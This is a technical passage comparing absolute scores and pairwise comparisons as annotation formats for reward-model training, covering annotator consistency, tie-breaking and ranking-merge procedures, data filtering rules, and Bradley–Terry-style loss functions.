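Better evidence of a real difference comes from what happened when Bansal and colleagues trained reward models. They trained one on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and had each pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. People then judged these responses against ones from an older OpenAI model, either by comparing or by scoring. The table shows how much each reward model's choices raised the win rate above that of a random Alpaca response:

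| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. Their results with human evaluators are convincing only for comparisons, which favoured the comparison-trained reward model by 5.9 points. Scoring favoured the score-trained reward model by just 0.7 points, or about four of the 553 prompts.

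The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 evaluated the responses. With a different type of reward model, training on scores led to a win rate of 47.7 per cent, against 42.0 per cent for training on comparisons, when GPT-3.5 scored the responses. When it compared them, training on comparisons was ahead by 47.3 to 43.9 per cent. The result was similar when the researchers converted the scores into pairs before training, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. Random errors alone are an unlikely cause, since they would make a reward model worse in both evaluations. The formats therefore seem to favour somewhat different responses, at least with this AI judge. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may overestimate the improvement.

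### When the same people use both formats

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each text in three ways. They marked major and minor errors in one translation at a time, marked errors with two translations in view, or simply chose the better translation on a five-point scale. The errors added up to a score, so marking them is a detailed kind of absolute scoring. The researchers converted everything into wins, losses and ties, then measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two annotators:

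| What translators did | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marked errors with both translations in view | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Chose the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of translation systems of similar quality. Annotators were hardly more consistent when choosing the better translation than when marking errors one translation at a time. They were most consistent when marking errors with both translations in view, so in this task seeing both translations helped more than replacing the score with a choice. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raw agreement was also almost the same for scores and comparisons.

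Translators marked shared errors more consistently when they saw both translations together. When an error appeared in both Chinese-to-English translations, translators who saw them one at a time marked the same words in both only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when they saw both. For English to German, the rate rose from 45 to 79 per cent. A translator who marks an error in one translation but misses it in the other creates a difference in scores that doesn't reflect a difference between the texts. This probably explains why only about 7 per cent of pairs tied when translations were scored one at a time, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when translators chose between them directly and could answer "about the same".

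Seeing a second translation also changed what translators noticed. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 Chinese-to-English segments and found many accuracy errors that translators had marked when comparing two translations side by side but had missed when marking one alone. This supports the idea that people judge by different qualities in each format, and it is stronger evidence than the explanations from Bansal's workers because the same people did both tasks. However, the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side tasks in 2024, so experience may have contributed to the difference.

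The order of two translations still often depended on the format. Scores given one at a time matched direct choices in 57 per cent of Chinese-to-English pairs and 54 per cent of English-to-German pairs, where chance alone would give about 40 per cent. But when Song and colleagues averaged over many texts, all three methods ranked the Chinese-to-English systems the same way. For English to German, only one pair of systems changed places, and the difference between them in the direct choices could easily have been due to chance. Inconsistent judgements of single pairs can therefore still produce a reliable ranking of models, though this is less helpful for training, where a model learns from each pair.

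Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a more closely matched study, but of images rather than text. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with 50 paintings and five experts in each of three categories. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and colour, and could consult reference paintings for each point on the scale at any time. Two days later, the same experts compared about half of all possible pairs within their category.

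The experts were more consistent when they compared paintings than when they scored them. The rank correlation between an expert's ranking and the group's consensus ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores. Rank correlation ignores whether an expert scores higher or lower overall, so such offsets can't explain the difference. The comparisons might have been more consistent because they provided more data. For each quality, an expert scored a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, so errors in the comparisons were much more likely to average out. The comparisons took around 108 hours in total and the scores took 7. The scores might have been just as consistent if the experts had spent another 100 hours scoring the paintings again.

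A fairer test used the same pairs for both formats. Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into wins, losses and ties, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, another version of kappa for several annotators. Kappa was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4 per cent of pairs when they compared them directly, and on 28.7 per cent when the researchers derived the results from scores. This is good evidence that comparing was more consistent, but part of the advantage may come from the coarse five-point scale, and the experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

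(The raw figures would make the difference look far larger. All five experts gave a painting the same score only 5.7 per cent of the time. But five people who answer at random are about eight times as likely to agree when they have three options as when they have five, so Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with the 42.4 per cent.)

Comparing helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, and least with colour. If the same is true of text, comparisons would help most with vague questions, such as which response is better overall, and less with questions that have detailed criteria.

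*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which comparing texts produced more robust rankings than rating them directly, and one that suggests the opposite. Rankings in social science also tend to use a lot of data. Coders compared each text with an average of about 38 others in the paper's dataset on fear of immigration, and about 20 in its dataset on negative political adverts. A developer with one comparison per pair of chatbot responses can't expect the same reliability.

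Absolute judgements can be more consistent than comparisons if the question is simple. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators judge AI-generated videos, either by passing or failing each one or by comparing two. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.494 for pass or fail and 0.352 for comparisons. Alpha corrects for chance, so the gap isn't explained by pass or fail having fewer possible answers. The criteria were fairly objective, such as whether a person's body looked deformed, and a single video may often have been easy to judge. Two videos made from the same prompt can be equally good or equally bad, which leaves annotators little basis for choosing between them.

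### How differently people use a scale

Zhao and colleagues' experts used the 1–5 scale in very different ways, even though they had reference paintings. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, though some of this spread may be due to the paintings they judged, since each panel had a different category. One expert gave the lowest or highest score 10 per cent of the time, and another 81 per cent.

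Differences in how widely annotators spread their scores change the gaps between responses. Suppose one annotator gives the sea-salt responses 8, 7, 7, 5 and 5, and another, who likes extreme scores, gives them 10, 8, 8, 4 and 4. They agree on the order, but the gap between A and B is 1 point for the first annotator and 2 for the second. A developer who trains only on gaps of at least 2 points would keep the second annotator's pair and drop the first's. Subtracting the first annotator's average from both sets of scores would not change these gaps.

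The usual remedy is to subtract each annotator's average from their scores and divide by the standard deviation of those scores, as Song and colleagues did with their error scores. In this example, both annotators' scores become 1.33, 0.5, 0.5, −1.17 and −1.17. As with Whitfill and Slocum's payment amounts, this works well only if everyone has judged similar responses. It also can't restore distinctions that an annotator never made. When four scores in five are a 1 or a 5, many different paintings must share a score.

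Annotators also have habits when they compare in pairs, so comparing doesn't remove every difference between them. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the share of ties ranged from none to 25.7 per cent, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Every expert chose painting A in more than half of the pairs, from 52.8 to 70.0 per cent. Either they favoured its position on the screen, or the better painting appeared there more often.

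Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats to get a more reliable order and a meaningful scale:

1. They selected paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on, from different parts of the scale, as fixed reference points.
2. They turned the comparisons into ratings with Elo, a system from chess in which the winner takes points from the loser and gains more for an unexpected win.
3. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved the ratings of the reference paintings part of the way towards the values that matched their scores.
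4. They converted all the ratings to the 1–5 scale with an S-shaped curve fitted to the reference paintings: score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−(a × rating + b))), where a and b are the fitted values.

The comparisons therefore mostly determine the order of the paintings, and the agreed scores determine what a 2 or a 4 means. A second method, based on a Bradley–Terry model with ties, gave the same result for 98.5 per cent of pairs, so the choice of formula hardly matters. Both methods used the same comparisons and reference paintings, however, so their agreement doesn't show that the final scores are right. The approach would be harder to apply to chatbots. The experts compared 50 paintings with one another, but a prompt may have only two to five responses, too few to provide reference points along the whole scale.

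### Whether annotators repeat their own judgements

Annotators disagree with each other partly because each of them would answer differently on another day. Measuring this requires the same annotator to judge the same responses more than once, and there are few such repeat judgements for chatbot responses.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the clearest figures for comparisons of text. Ten people repeated their choices and, overall, preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0 per cent. They could also answer "about the same", so random answers would match only around 41 per cent of the time. The researchers considered the "slightly better" judgements too unreliable and used only the "much better" ones to train and test their model, which left 291 pairs from 821 usable judgements. Dropping the rest made the data cleaner but left no examples of close decisions for a model to learn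 from.

*AttuneBench* (2026) reports that one participant returned to their own conversation weeks later and tried to reproduce their original answers. They matched 60 per cent of their choices between responses. They repeated all of their ratings for clarity but none of their ratings for how well a response fitted the situation. With only one person and one conversation, this evidence is little more than anecdotal.

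Zhao and colleagues' experts were much more consistent. When they compared the same two paintings again, they made the same choice between 78.3 and 93.3 per cent of the time. But as few as ten other pairs separated the two judgements, so the experts may have remembered their first answer. They were also specialists with detailed criteria.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or 19.9 per cent, the scores differed by 15 points or more. Of these, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, response and model, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored an accurate answer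 about geocaching 89 the first time and 15 the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where people give a score without a real opinion. A greeting seems a likely case, since there is little in it to judge. In 14 other cases, they think people had real but conflicting reasons. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. These labels are the researchers' interpretation. A person's score may also depend on what else they had just read, and a greeting could reasonably get a lower score in the middle of a conversation than at the start.

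We can't conclude that scores are easier to repeat than comparisons, even though 80 per cent of scores were within 15 points and only 68 per cent of choices were the same. People may use only part of a 100-point scale, which would bring their scores closer together. Two scores 10 points apart also count as consistent, even though that gap could reverse the order of two responses. A fair test would have the same people score and compare the same responses twice, then convert the scores into pairs.

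Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent without judging carefully, because their scores have little room to vary.

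## Breaking ties with a side-by-side judgement

If two responses get the same score, the scores don't determine which one is "chosen". Side-by-side judgement is slower than scoring, so a developer can keep absolute scoring as the main method and have annotators compare two responses directly only when their scores match.

### How often scores tie

Suppose annotators score from 0 to 10 but in practice use only the scores from 5 to 10, in these proportions (which are illustrative and not from a real dataset):

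| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

The chance that two independent responses both get a 7 is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Adding up the same calculation for all six scores gives a 23 per cent chance that a pair ties. With five responses per prompt, only about 4 per cent of prompts would have five different scores. In 39 per cent of prompts, two or more responses would share the top score, which is a problem for developers who want to train on the best response.

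Ties may be more common than this in real data, because responses to the same prompt are often similar. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 27 per cent of pairs had equal helpfulness scores on a five-level scale.

In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers judge replies to people's worries about vaccines. Each reply was supposed to build on an opinion the reader already held. Scores from 1 to 5 produced ties in 19.5 per cent of pairs, while workers who compared the replies directly answered "equal" in only 8.5 per cent. The workers also agreed with one another more when comparing (57.3 per cent) than when scoring (44.2 per cent), and Stureborg and colleagues think ties are one reason. If wins were split evenly between the two replies, random answers would agree about 43 per cent of the time with the lower tie rate and 36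 per cent with the higher one, so ties could explain about half of the difference in agreement.

Direct comparison doesn't always produce so few ties. *DIAL* (2026) gives counts for three datasets of human comparisons. People called 11 per cent of pairs a tie in PandaLM and 30 per cent in MT-Bench. In Chatbot Arena, they called 11 per cent a tie and another 19 per cent "both bad". A side-by-side judgement that allows "equal" will therefore leave some ties unbroken.

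### How the CHEEMS annotators break ties

Published first-hand accounts of people scoring from 0 to 10 and then breaking ties side by side are hard to find. The closest documented case is *CHEEMS*, in which Wen and colleagues had annotators score from 0 to 5. They used the procedure to build a benchmark for testing Chinese reward models:

1. Annotators score each response, using the anchors.
2. They group the responses that have the same score.
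3. Within each group, they compare the responses in pairs and answer "good" if the first is better, "bad" if the second is better, or "same".
4. They combine the scores and comparisons into a full ranking, such as A > C > B = D > E.
5. They check the ranking against the scores and resolve any contradictions.

In the third step, annotators judge by overall user preference, without detailed criteria. This makes some sense, since the detailed criteria have just failed to separate the responses, and applying them again might only produce "same".

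The purpose of the last step is less clear. If annotators only reorder responses within a group, the ranking can't contradict the scores. A contradiction could come from a mistake in writing out the ranking or from a change of mind. For example, an annotator who sees two responses scored 3 side by side may realise that one of them deserved a 4. Wen and colleagues don't specify whether the score or the ranking should then change. Changing the score seems better, because it corrects the response's position relative to all the others, not just those in its group.

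The researchers had used their quality checks for more than six months in other annotation projects before building the benchmark. However, they did not test the tie-break separately, so there is no evidence of how much it improved the data.

### Merging contradictory rankings

Because the *CHEEMS* annotators work on overlapping groups of three responses, five of the ten pairs for each prompt appear in two groups, and the annotators may disagree about them. Wen and colleagues combine the judgements with an algorithm:

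1. It represents each response as a point and draws an arrow from the better response to the worse one for every judgement. For "same", it draws an arrow in each direction.
2. It searches for cycles, where following the arrows leads back to the starting point.
3. It merges all the responses in a cycle into one point, which keeps their arrows to and from other responses.
4. It repeats the search until no cycles are left.
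5. It ranks first any point that no arrow leads to, removes it, and continues with the rest. Merged responses share a rank.

Suppose one annotator prefers response B to C and another prefers C to B. The arrows between B and C then run in both directions, so the algorithm merges the two responses and they tie. This is sensible because two people tried to separate the responses and disagreed.

A large disagreement has a more drastic effect. Suppose the judgements of four annotators fit the order A > B > C > D > E, but the fifth ranks E above A. The arrows lead from A through B, C and D to E and back to A, so all five responses merge and the prompt yields no pairs. The algorithm doesn't count how many judgements support each arrow, so the other four annotators can't outvote the fifth. Wen and colleagues justify merging by assuming that responses in a cycle are of similar quality. That is plausible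 for B and C but not for A and E, where a mistake by one annotator is more likely. A majority vote or a fitted Bradley–Terry model would keep more of the order, but could produce a winner where annotators are really divided.

The benchmark has 2,492 prompts with five responses each, which makes 24,920 pairs. Of these, 17,600 have a winner, and the other 29 per cent are still tied after the side-by-side judgements. Some of the ties are presumably pairs that annotators called "same", and others are the result of merging.

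Wen and colleagues also report how often the original judgements conflicted with the ranking that the algorithm produced, both for people and for the AI judge GPT-4o:

| | Prompts from public datasets | Prompts from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 31.7% |

They conclude that GPT-4o is less consistent than people. This is probably right, but the two figures measure different things. The human conflicts include disagreements between annotators, while GPT-4o's are all between its own judgements, which makes its higher figures more striking. On the other hand, people ranked three responses at once, so they could easily avoid cycles within a group, while GPT-4o judged each pair separately.

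The ratios are also not error rates, because one bad judgement can merge five responses into a tie. Every judgement that put one of those responses above another then conflicts with the tie, including the correct ones.

For their larger training dataset, the researchers used mostly GPT-4o comparisons. To remove cycles, they trained a reward model on the human judgements and used it to filter out comparisons until the rest formed a consistent order. This avoids turning every cycle into a tie, but which judgements are kept then depends on the reward model.

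### Two comparisons instead of ten

In the sea-salt example, responses A to E scored 8, 7, 7, 5 and 5. These scores give a winner in eight of the ten pairs but leave B tied with C and D tied with E. The annotator looks at B and C side by side and prefers C, perhaps because it explains more clearly how salt gets from rocks to the sea. D and E seem equally good, so the annotator answers "same". The ranking is now A > C > B > D = E, with a winner in nine pairs.

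This took two side-by-side judgements. Including the five scores, the annotator made seven judgements and did nine readings, five for the scores and four for the comparisons. Comparing every pair separately would have taken ten judgements and 20 readings. Sorting the responses with well-chosen comparisons would take at most seven judgements, but up to 14 readings. The annotator may also remember B and C well enough to skim them the second time.

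How much work the tie-break saves depends on how the scores are spread:

| Scores | Side-by-side judgements |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 0 |
| 8, 7, 7, 5, 5 | 2 |
| 8, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 3 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 5 | 6 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 10 |

These numbers hold only if annotators compare every pair within a group. If all five responses get a 7, the annotator has to make all ten comparisons after scoring. The procedure therefore requires the fewest comparisons when the guidelines spread the scores out, and the most when annotators give almost everything the same score.

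### Whether to re-examine small gaps too

Annotators compare two responses side by side if their scores tie but not if the scores differ by one point, which is hard to justify. Suppose an annotator would rate two responses 7.4 and 7.6 if fractions were allowed. Rounding turns these scores into 7 and 8, so the second response wins without a comparison. Two other responses that would get 6.6 and 7.4 both round to 7, so the annotator has to compare them, although their unrounded scores are four times as far apart.

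One-point gaps are also unreliable because of random errors. In the earlier model, an annotator who scored two responses that were truly one point apart got their order wrong 24 per cent of the time. The same model can show when a side-by-side judgement is worth making. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 2 points, one annotator scores both responses, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If comparing also has an error of 1, independent of the errors in the scores, the results are:

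| Gap between the scores | Chance that the higher-scored response is better | Chance that a comparison picks the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (a random pick) | 79% |
| 1 | 74% | 82% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |

The side-by-side comparison helps most when two responses have the same score, where their true difference still averages about 1 point in this model. It helps moderately when the scores differ by one point, but when they differ by two, it is slightly worse than going by the scores.

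A side-by-side comparison is easier to justify for ties than for one-point gaps. If comparing is no more precise than scoring both responses again and subtracting, it still gets 73 per cent of ties right. For one-point gaps it gets 76 per cent right, but the original scores already get 74 per cent right. An annotator who misread a response may also misread it again, in which case the comparison adds even less.

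Re-examining small gaps also takes much more work. With the illustrative shares above, 39 per cent of pairs differ by exactly one point. Annotators would have to compare these pairs as well as the ties, or 62 per cent of all pairs, which would undo most of the saving from scoring. In the sea-salt example, they would also have to compare A with B and A with C, making four comparisons instead of two.

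The extra comparisons can also create cycles. Suppose three responses score 8, 7 and 6, and the annotator compares only responses whose scores differ by one point. If the 7 beats the 8 and the 6 beats the 7, the comparisons imply that the 6 is better than the 8, even though its score is lower. When annotators compare only exact ties, a cycle in one person's judgements needs at least three responses with the same score.

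HelpSteer2-Preference gives a rough idea of what a developer misses by comparing only ties, because its annotators compared every pair. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5 per cent still got a consistent preference, which is about 12 per cent of all pairs. But Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also found that 7.4 per cent of pairs had different scores and no overall preference, which they attribute to disagreement between annotators. In those pairs, the higher-scored response would have counted as the winner if annotators had compared only ties.

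### What the tie-break adds to the scores

In *CHEEMS*, annotators score responses on harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness, but break ties by overall preference, which can depend on other qualities. Suppose response A scores highest, B and C tie, and C wins the tie-break because it is livelier. If C is also livelier than A, an annotator might prefer it overall, but nobody compares the two this way because A has the higher score. The final order, A > C > B, takes liveliness into account only where the scores are equal.

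Using a side-by-side judgement only to break ties in scores works like an Olympic medal table, where silver medals count only between countries with the same number of golds. This is reasonable if the scoring criteria matter more. But training will treat pairs decided by scores and pairs decided by the tie-break the same way, unless the developer records which is which and uses that information. Someone who later studies what annotators prefer could also be misled, because "better" would mean a higher score in some pairs and a win in the side-by-side judgement in others.

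Close decisions can also be hard to repeat. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose instructions also emphasised overall preference, left "slightly better" judgements out of its tests because they were too inconsistent. Many tie-breaks will be this close, so annotators should be able to answer "same".

Letting annotators answer "same" is especially important in a benchmark. Wen and colleagues score reward models partly by exact match, which counts a prompt as correct only if the model gets every pair right. On the prompts from public datasets, a leading reward model ordered 75 per cent of pairs correctly but got every pair right for only 33 per cent of prompts. If annotators had to pick a winner between two equally good responses, even a perfect reward model would get that pair wrong half the time and so fail the whole prompt. The benchmark avoids this by leaving out pairs that annotators mark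 "same".

A tie-break also doesn't measure the size of the gap. C now ranks above B, but both still have a score of 7. The developer could change C's score to 7.5, but no annotator chose that number, and the true difference could be larger or smaller. Annotators could instead rate the winner "slightly better" or "much better", although after a tie most would probably choose "slightly better".

Many developers train only on pairs whose scores differ by at least 2 points. They would discard the B–C pair whichever response won, so breaking the tie would be wasted work for them.

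### Finer scores and averages

Developers can also try to prevent ties. The AI judge for *Apertus 1.5* gives whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the developers average the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gave a probability of 60 per cent to a 4 and 40 per cent to a 5, the score is 4.4. They then average the scores for four aspects of the response, so exact ties are rare.

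Stureborg and colleagues could not get these probabilities for GPT-4-Turbo, so they approximated them by having it score each response 100 times and taking the mean. In early experiments for *TaP*, Jin and colleagues found that AI judges often gave identical scores to similar responses when judging them one at a time. They therefore showed the judges two responses together and had them score each one's relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then repeated this with the order swapped. Each response's final score is the mean of its eight scores, four from each order.

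These methods are fairly cheap to run with an AI judge, but finer scores aren't necessarily more accurate. If two responses score 4.41 and 4.40, the difference could easily be due to chance, so calling the first one the winner is little better than guessing. A developer still has to decide which gaps are too small to count.

People can't report the probabilities behind their scores, but developers can average the scores of several people. With three annotators and five responses, this takes 15 readings, compared with nine for one annotator who scores and then breaks two ties. Averaging reduces random error in the gap between any two responses' scores, while a tie-break improves only the pairs that tied. If developers mostly doubt the one-point gaps, averaging is probably the better use of the money.

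### Discarding ties or choosing by rule

The simplest option is to leave ties out. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues leave out pairs whose preferences average to zero, but still publish those pairs for others to use.

Stricter filters can remove most of a dataset. In *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), three AI judges scored two answers to each of 2,134 questions about EU financial regulation. The developers kept a pair only if all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one scored the two answers 1.5 or more points apart. The judges were unanimous on 40.2 per cent of questions, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each had picked at random. Only 359 pairs, or 16.8 per cent, met both conditions. This may not matter if new prompts are easy to get, but specialised questions are harder to replace. The remaining pairs also overrepresent obvious differences, so the model trains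 on few subtle ones.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, avoid most of the problem by pairing only the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses to each prompt for training. Their model writes four responses per prompt, and an AI judge scores their helpfulness from 1 to 10. If several responses share the top or bottom score, they pick one of them at random. They keep a pair only if the top score is above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the bottom score.

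For the sea-salt scores, this method would make A the chosen response. It allows up to two rejected responses, so it could use both D and E, and neither tie would need breaking. Breaking ties at random is harmless here because tied responses are never paired with each other. If A and B both had an 8, either would be a good example to pair with a 5. Random choice would be much worse if the developer trained on B against C, because the recorded winner would be arbitrary.

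The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which covers a family of Chinese language models, describes a different way to break ties. An AI judge scores answers to open-ended prompts from 0 to 10, and a chosen response needs at least an 8. If several responses share the top score, the developers prefer one written by a TeleChat model over one from another developer's model, because DPO can work less well on text that differs from what the model itself would write. Rejected responses always come from TeleChat models, so the model learns from its own mistakes. The chosen response must also score at least 2 points higher than the rejected one, because an AI judge's scores are unstable.

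Under this rule, the developers choose the response that is more useful for training without trying to find the better one. That is sensible if the two are equally good. But two responses that both score 9 may still differ in quality, and if the other model's answer was slightly better, the developers give up that improvement.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) combines judge scores with other measures, including response length and the language the model reasoned in. It pairs the best of four responses with the worst, and keeps the pair only if their combined scores differ by at least 1.0 and the chosen response has the longer final answer. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had instructions to break ties by preferring the shorter response. Either rule may suit its project, but over thousands of pairs it can teach the model to write longer or shorter answers, even if no annotator cared about length.

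### Asking for both judgements every time

Developers can also collect both scores and a comparison for every pair, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2-Preference. *Command A* also uses both, but to compare finished models rather than to create training data.

When each prompt has two responses, asking annotators to compare them even when their scores differ adds little work, because they have already read both. It also catches contradictions that a tie-break would miss. If someone gives A a 4 and B a 3 but then prefers B, at least one of those judgements should be rechecked. With five responses, comparing every pair would add ten comparisons to the five scores, so it makes more sense to compare only the responses that tie.

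### Treating a tie as information

A tie can be useful information in itself. If annotators find long and short answers equally good, a model can learn from this that length doesn't matter. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for such answers, because it gives probabilities only for A winning and B winning. Statisticians have extended it in two well-known ways, both with an extra number, ν, that controls how common ties are. If d is the difference between the hidden values of A and B, the formulas are:

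- Rao–Kupper: P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + νe^(−d)) and P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + νe^d), with the remaining probability for a tie
- Davidson: P(tie) = ν / (ν + e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))

The Rao–Kupper model amounts to assuming that annotators answer "equal" whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold. In both models, ties are most likely between responses of equal quality, but they become rarer more quickly in the Rao–Kupper model as the difference in quality grows. With ν set to 2 in the Rao–Kupper model and 1 in the Davidson model, equal responses tie a third of the time in both. If the difference is 3, they tie 7 per cent of the time in the Rao–Kupper model and 18 per cent in the Davidson model. The Davidson model therefore fits better when annotators sometimes answer "equal" even though one response is clearly better.

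Developers can replace the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with either formula. A tied pair then trains the model to keep the difference between the two responses small, whereas ordinary DPO needs a winner.

A single value of ν for a whole dataset is unlikely to be accurate, since people and AI judges differ in how readily they answer "equal". The 21 judges in *DIAL* declared ties in under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent of their judgements, and the study excluded another model that declared ties more than half the time. *DIAL* left ties out of its main analysis, and counting each tie as half a win led to the same broad conclusions. A simple treatment of ties may often be enough for ranking models or judges. A full model of ties is more likely to be worthwhile when ties are frequent and the developer wants to learn from each pair.

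## Training on scores and training on comparisons

To train a reward model, a developer chooses a loss and adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss is a formula that measures how badly the model's numbers fit the annotators' judgements. Scores and comparisons need different losses, and some losses ignore how much better one response was than the other.

### Four losses for one pair

In the sea-salt example, response A scored 8 and response D scored 5. Suppose an annotator also compared them and called A "much better", which the developer stores as a preference strength, m, of 3. A half-trained reward model gives A a 7 and D a 6, so it has the right order but a gap of 1 point instead of 3. Here is how four common losses treat this pair, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry formula and ln is the natural logarithm:

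| Loss | Formula | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (predicted score − annotator's score)², added up | (7 − 8)² + (6 − 5)² = 2 |
| Bradley–Terry | −ln σ(gap) | −ln σ(1) = 0.31 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | −ln σ(gap − m) | −ln σ(1 − 3) = 2.13 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | −m × ln σ(gap) | 3 × 0.31 = 0.94 |

(The units differ, so a loss of 2 in one row isn't worse than 0.31 in another.)

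Training with squared error is called regression. It pulls A's number up towards 8 and D's down towards 5, and it would do the same if the two responses answered different prompts.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on how far the model scores the preferred response, A, above D, so the annotator's "much better" has no effect. With a gap of 1, the model gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the gap grew to 3, the loss would fall to 0.05, and if the model put D ahead by 1, it would rise to 1.31.

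The other two losses use the preference strength m in different ways. The margin version, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, stays high until the model scores A well above B. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced the scaled version, which they compare to showing the model the same pair m times.

They prefer scaling partly because of cases like this one. The margin loss of 2.13 for a correct prediction with too small a gap is the same as the loss for putting a "slightly better" pair in the wrong order by 1 point. They worry that a loss this high could push the model away from correct predictions. The margin loss always pushes A further ahead, so this can't happen on the pair itself, but training to widen this gap may make the model get other pairs wrong. Scaling penalizes bad mistakes more heavily. If the model put D ahead by 3, the scaled loss would be 9.15 and the margin loss 6.00.

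### Ties and large gaps

A model trained with squared error can learn from ties. B and C both scored 7, so the model learns to give each of them a 7. Plain Bradley–Terry requires a winner, so developers usually leave out tied pairs. Scaling the loss by a strength of 0 has the same effect. But with a margin of 0, the margin loss becomes plain Bradley–Terry, so the model still learns to separate the two responses. Meta tried this margin for its lowest grade, which annotators also used when they were unsure.

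A developer who wants the model to learn that two responses are equal can count the tie as half a win for each, so that the loss is lowest at a gap of 0. A developer can likewise give each grade a probability. If "much better" means a 95 per cent chance of winning, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9. For a grade that means a 65 per cent chance, it is lowest at 0.6.

Large gaps show another difference. The next table gives the strength with which each loss pushes A and D apart as the model's gap grows, if the annotators' gap is 3 and the model's two numbers average 6.5:

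| Loss | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 0 | −3 (pulls them together) |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| With a margin of 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Scaled by 3 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.007 |

Only squared error penalises a gap for being too large. For any one comparison, the other three losses keep falling as the gap widens, though the decrease soon becomes tiny, and in practice conflicting examples or the end of training stop the gap from growing. With the scaled loss, preference strength therefore changes the ideal gap only where judgements conflict. If half the annotators called A "much better" and the other half called D "slightly better", the scaled loss would be lowest with A ahead by 1.1, while the plain Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest with the two scores equal.

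This difference affects how developers can use the model. The regression models of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues mostly give scores between 0 and 4, like the annotators, so a developer can keep every response above 3. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a set of test responses. These scores are only useful for comparing responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing these models on held-out pairs, on calibration and on what happens when developers use them, instead of treating their raw scores as measures of quality.

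A model that predicts scores well will usually order responses well too. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error also lowers an upper limit on how often the model misorders pairs. But a model with a smaller error can still misorder a particular pair. Suppose A and B deserve scores of 8 and 7. Predictions of 7.4 and 7.6 have a total squared error of 0.72 but put B first, while predictions of 9.5 and 5.5 have an error of 4.5 and the right order.

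Developers can also train on comparisons one response at a time. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost, without showing it the response it was compared with. They use the classifier's output, before conversion to a probability, as the reward. This works with standard software and doesn't need the Bradley–Terry structure. However, a mediocre answer can win often if the other answers to its prompt are terrible, so the reward still isn't an absolute measure of quality.

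### What conversion to pairs loses

Developers who convert scores into pairs for a Bradley–Terry loss or DPO lose the absolute level of the scores, but they can keep the 3-point gap between A and D as a margin or a weight.

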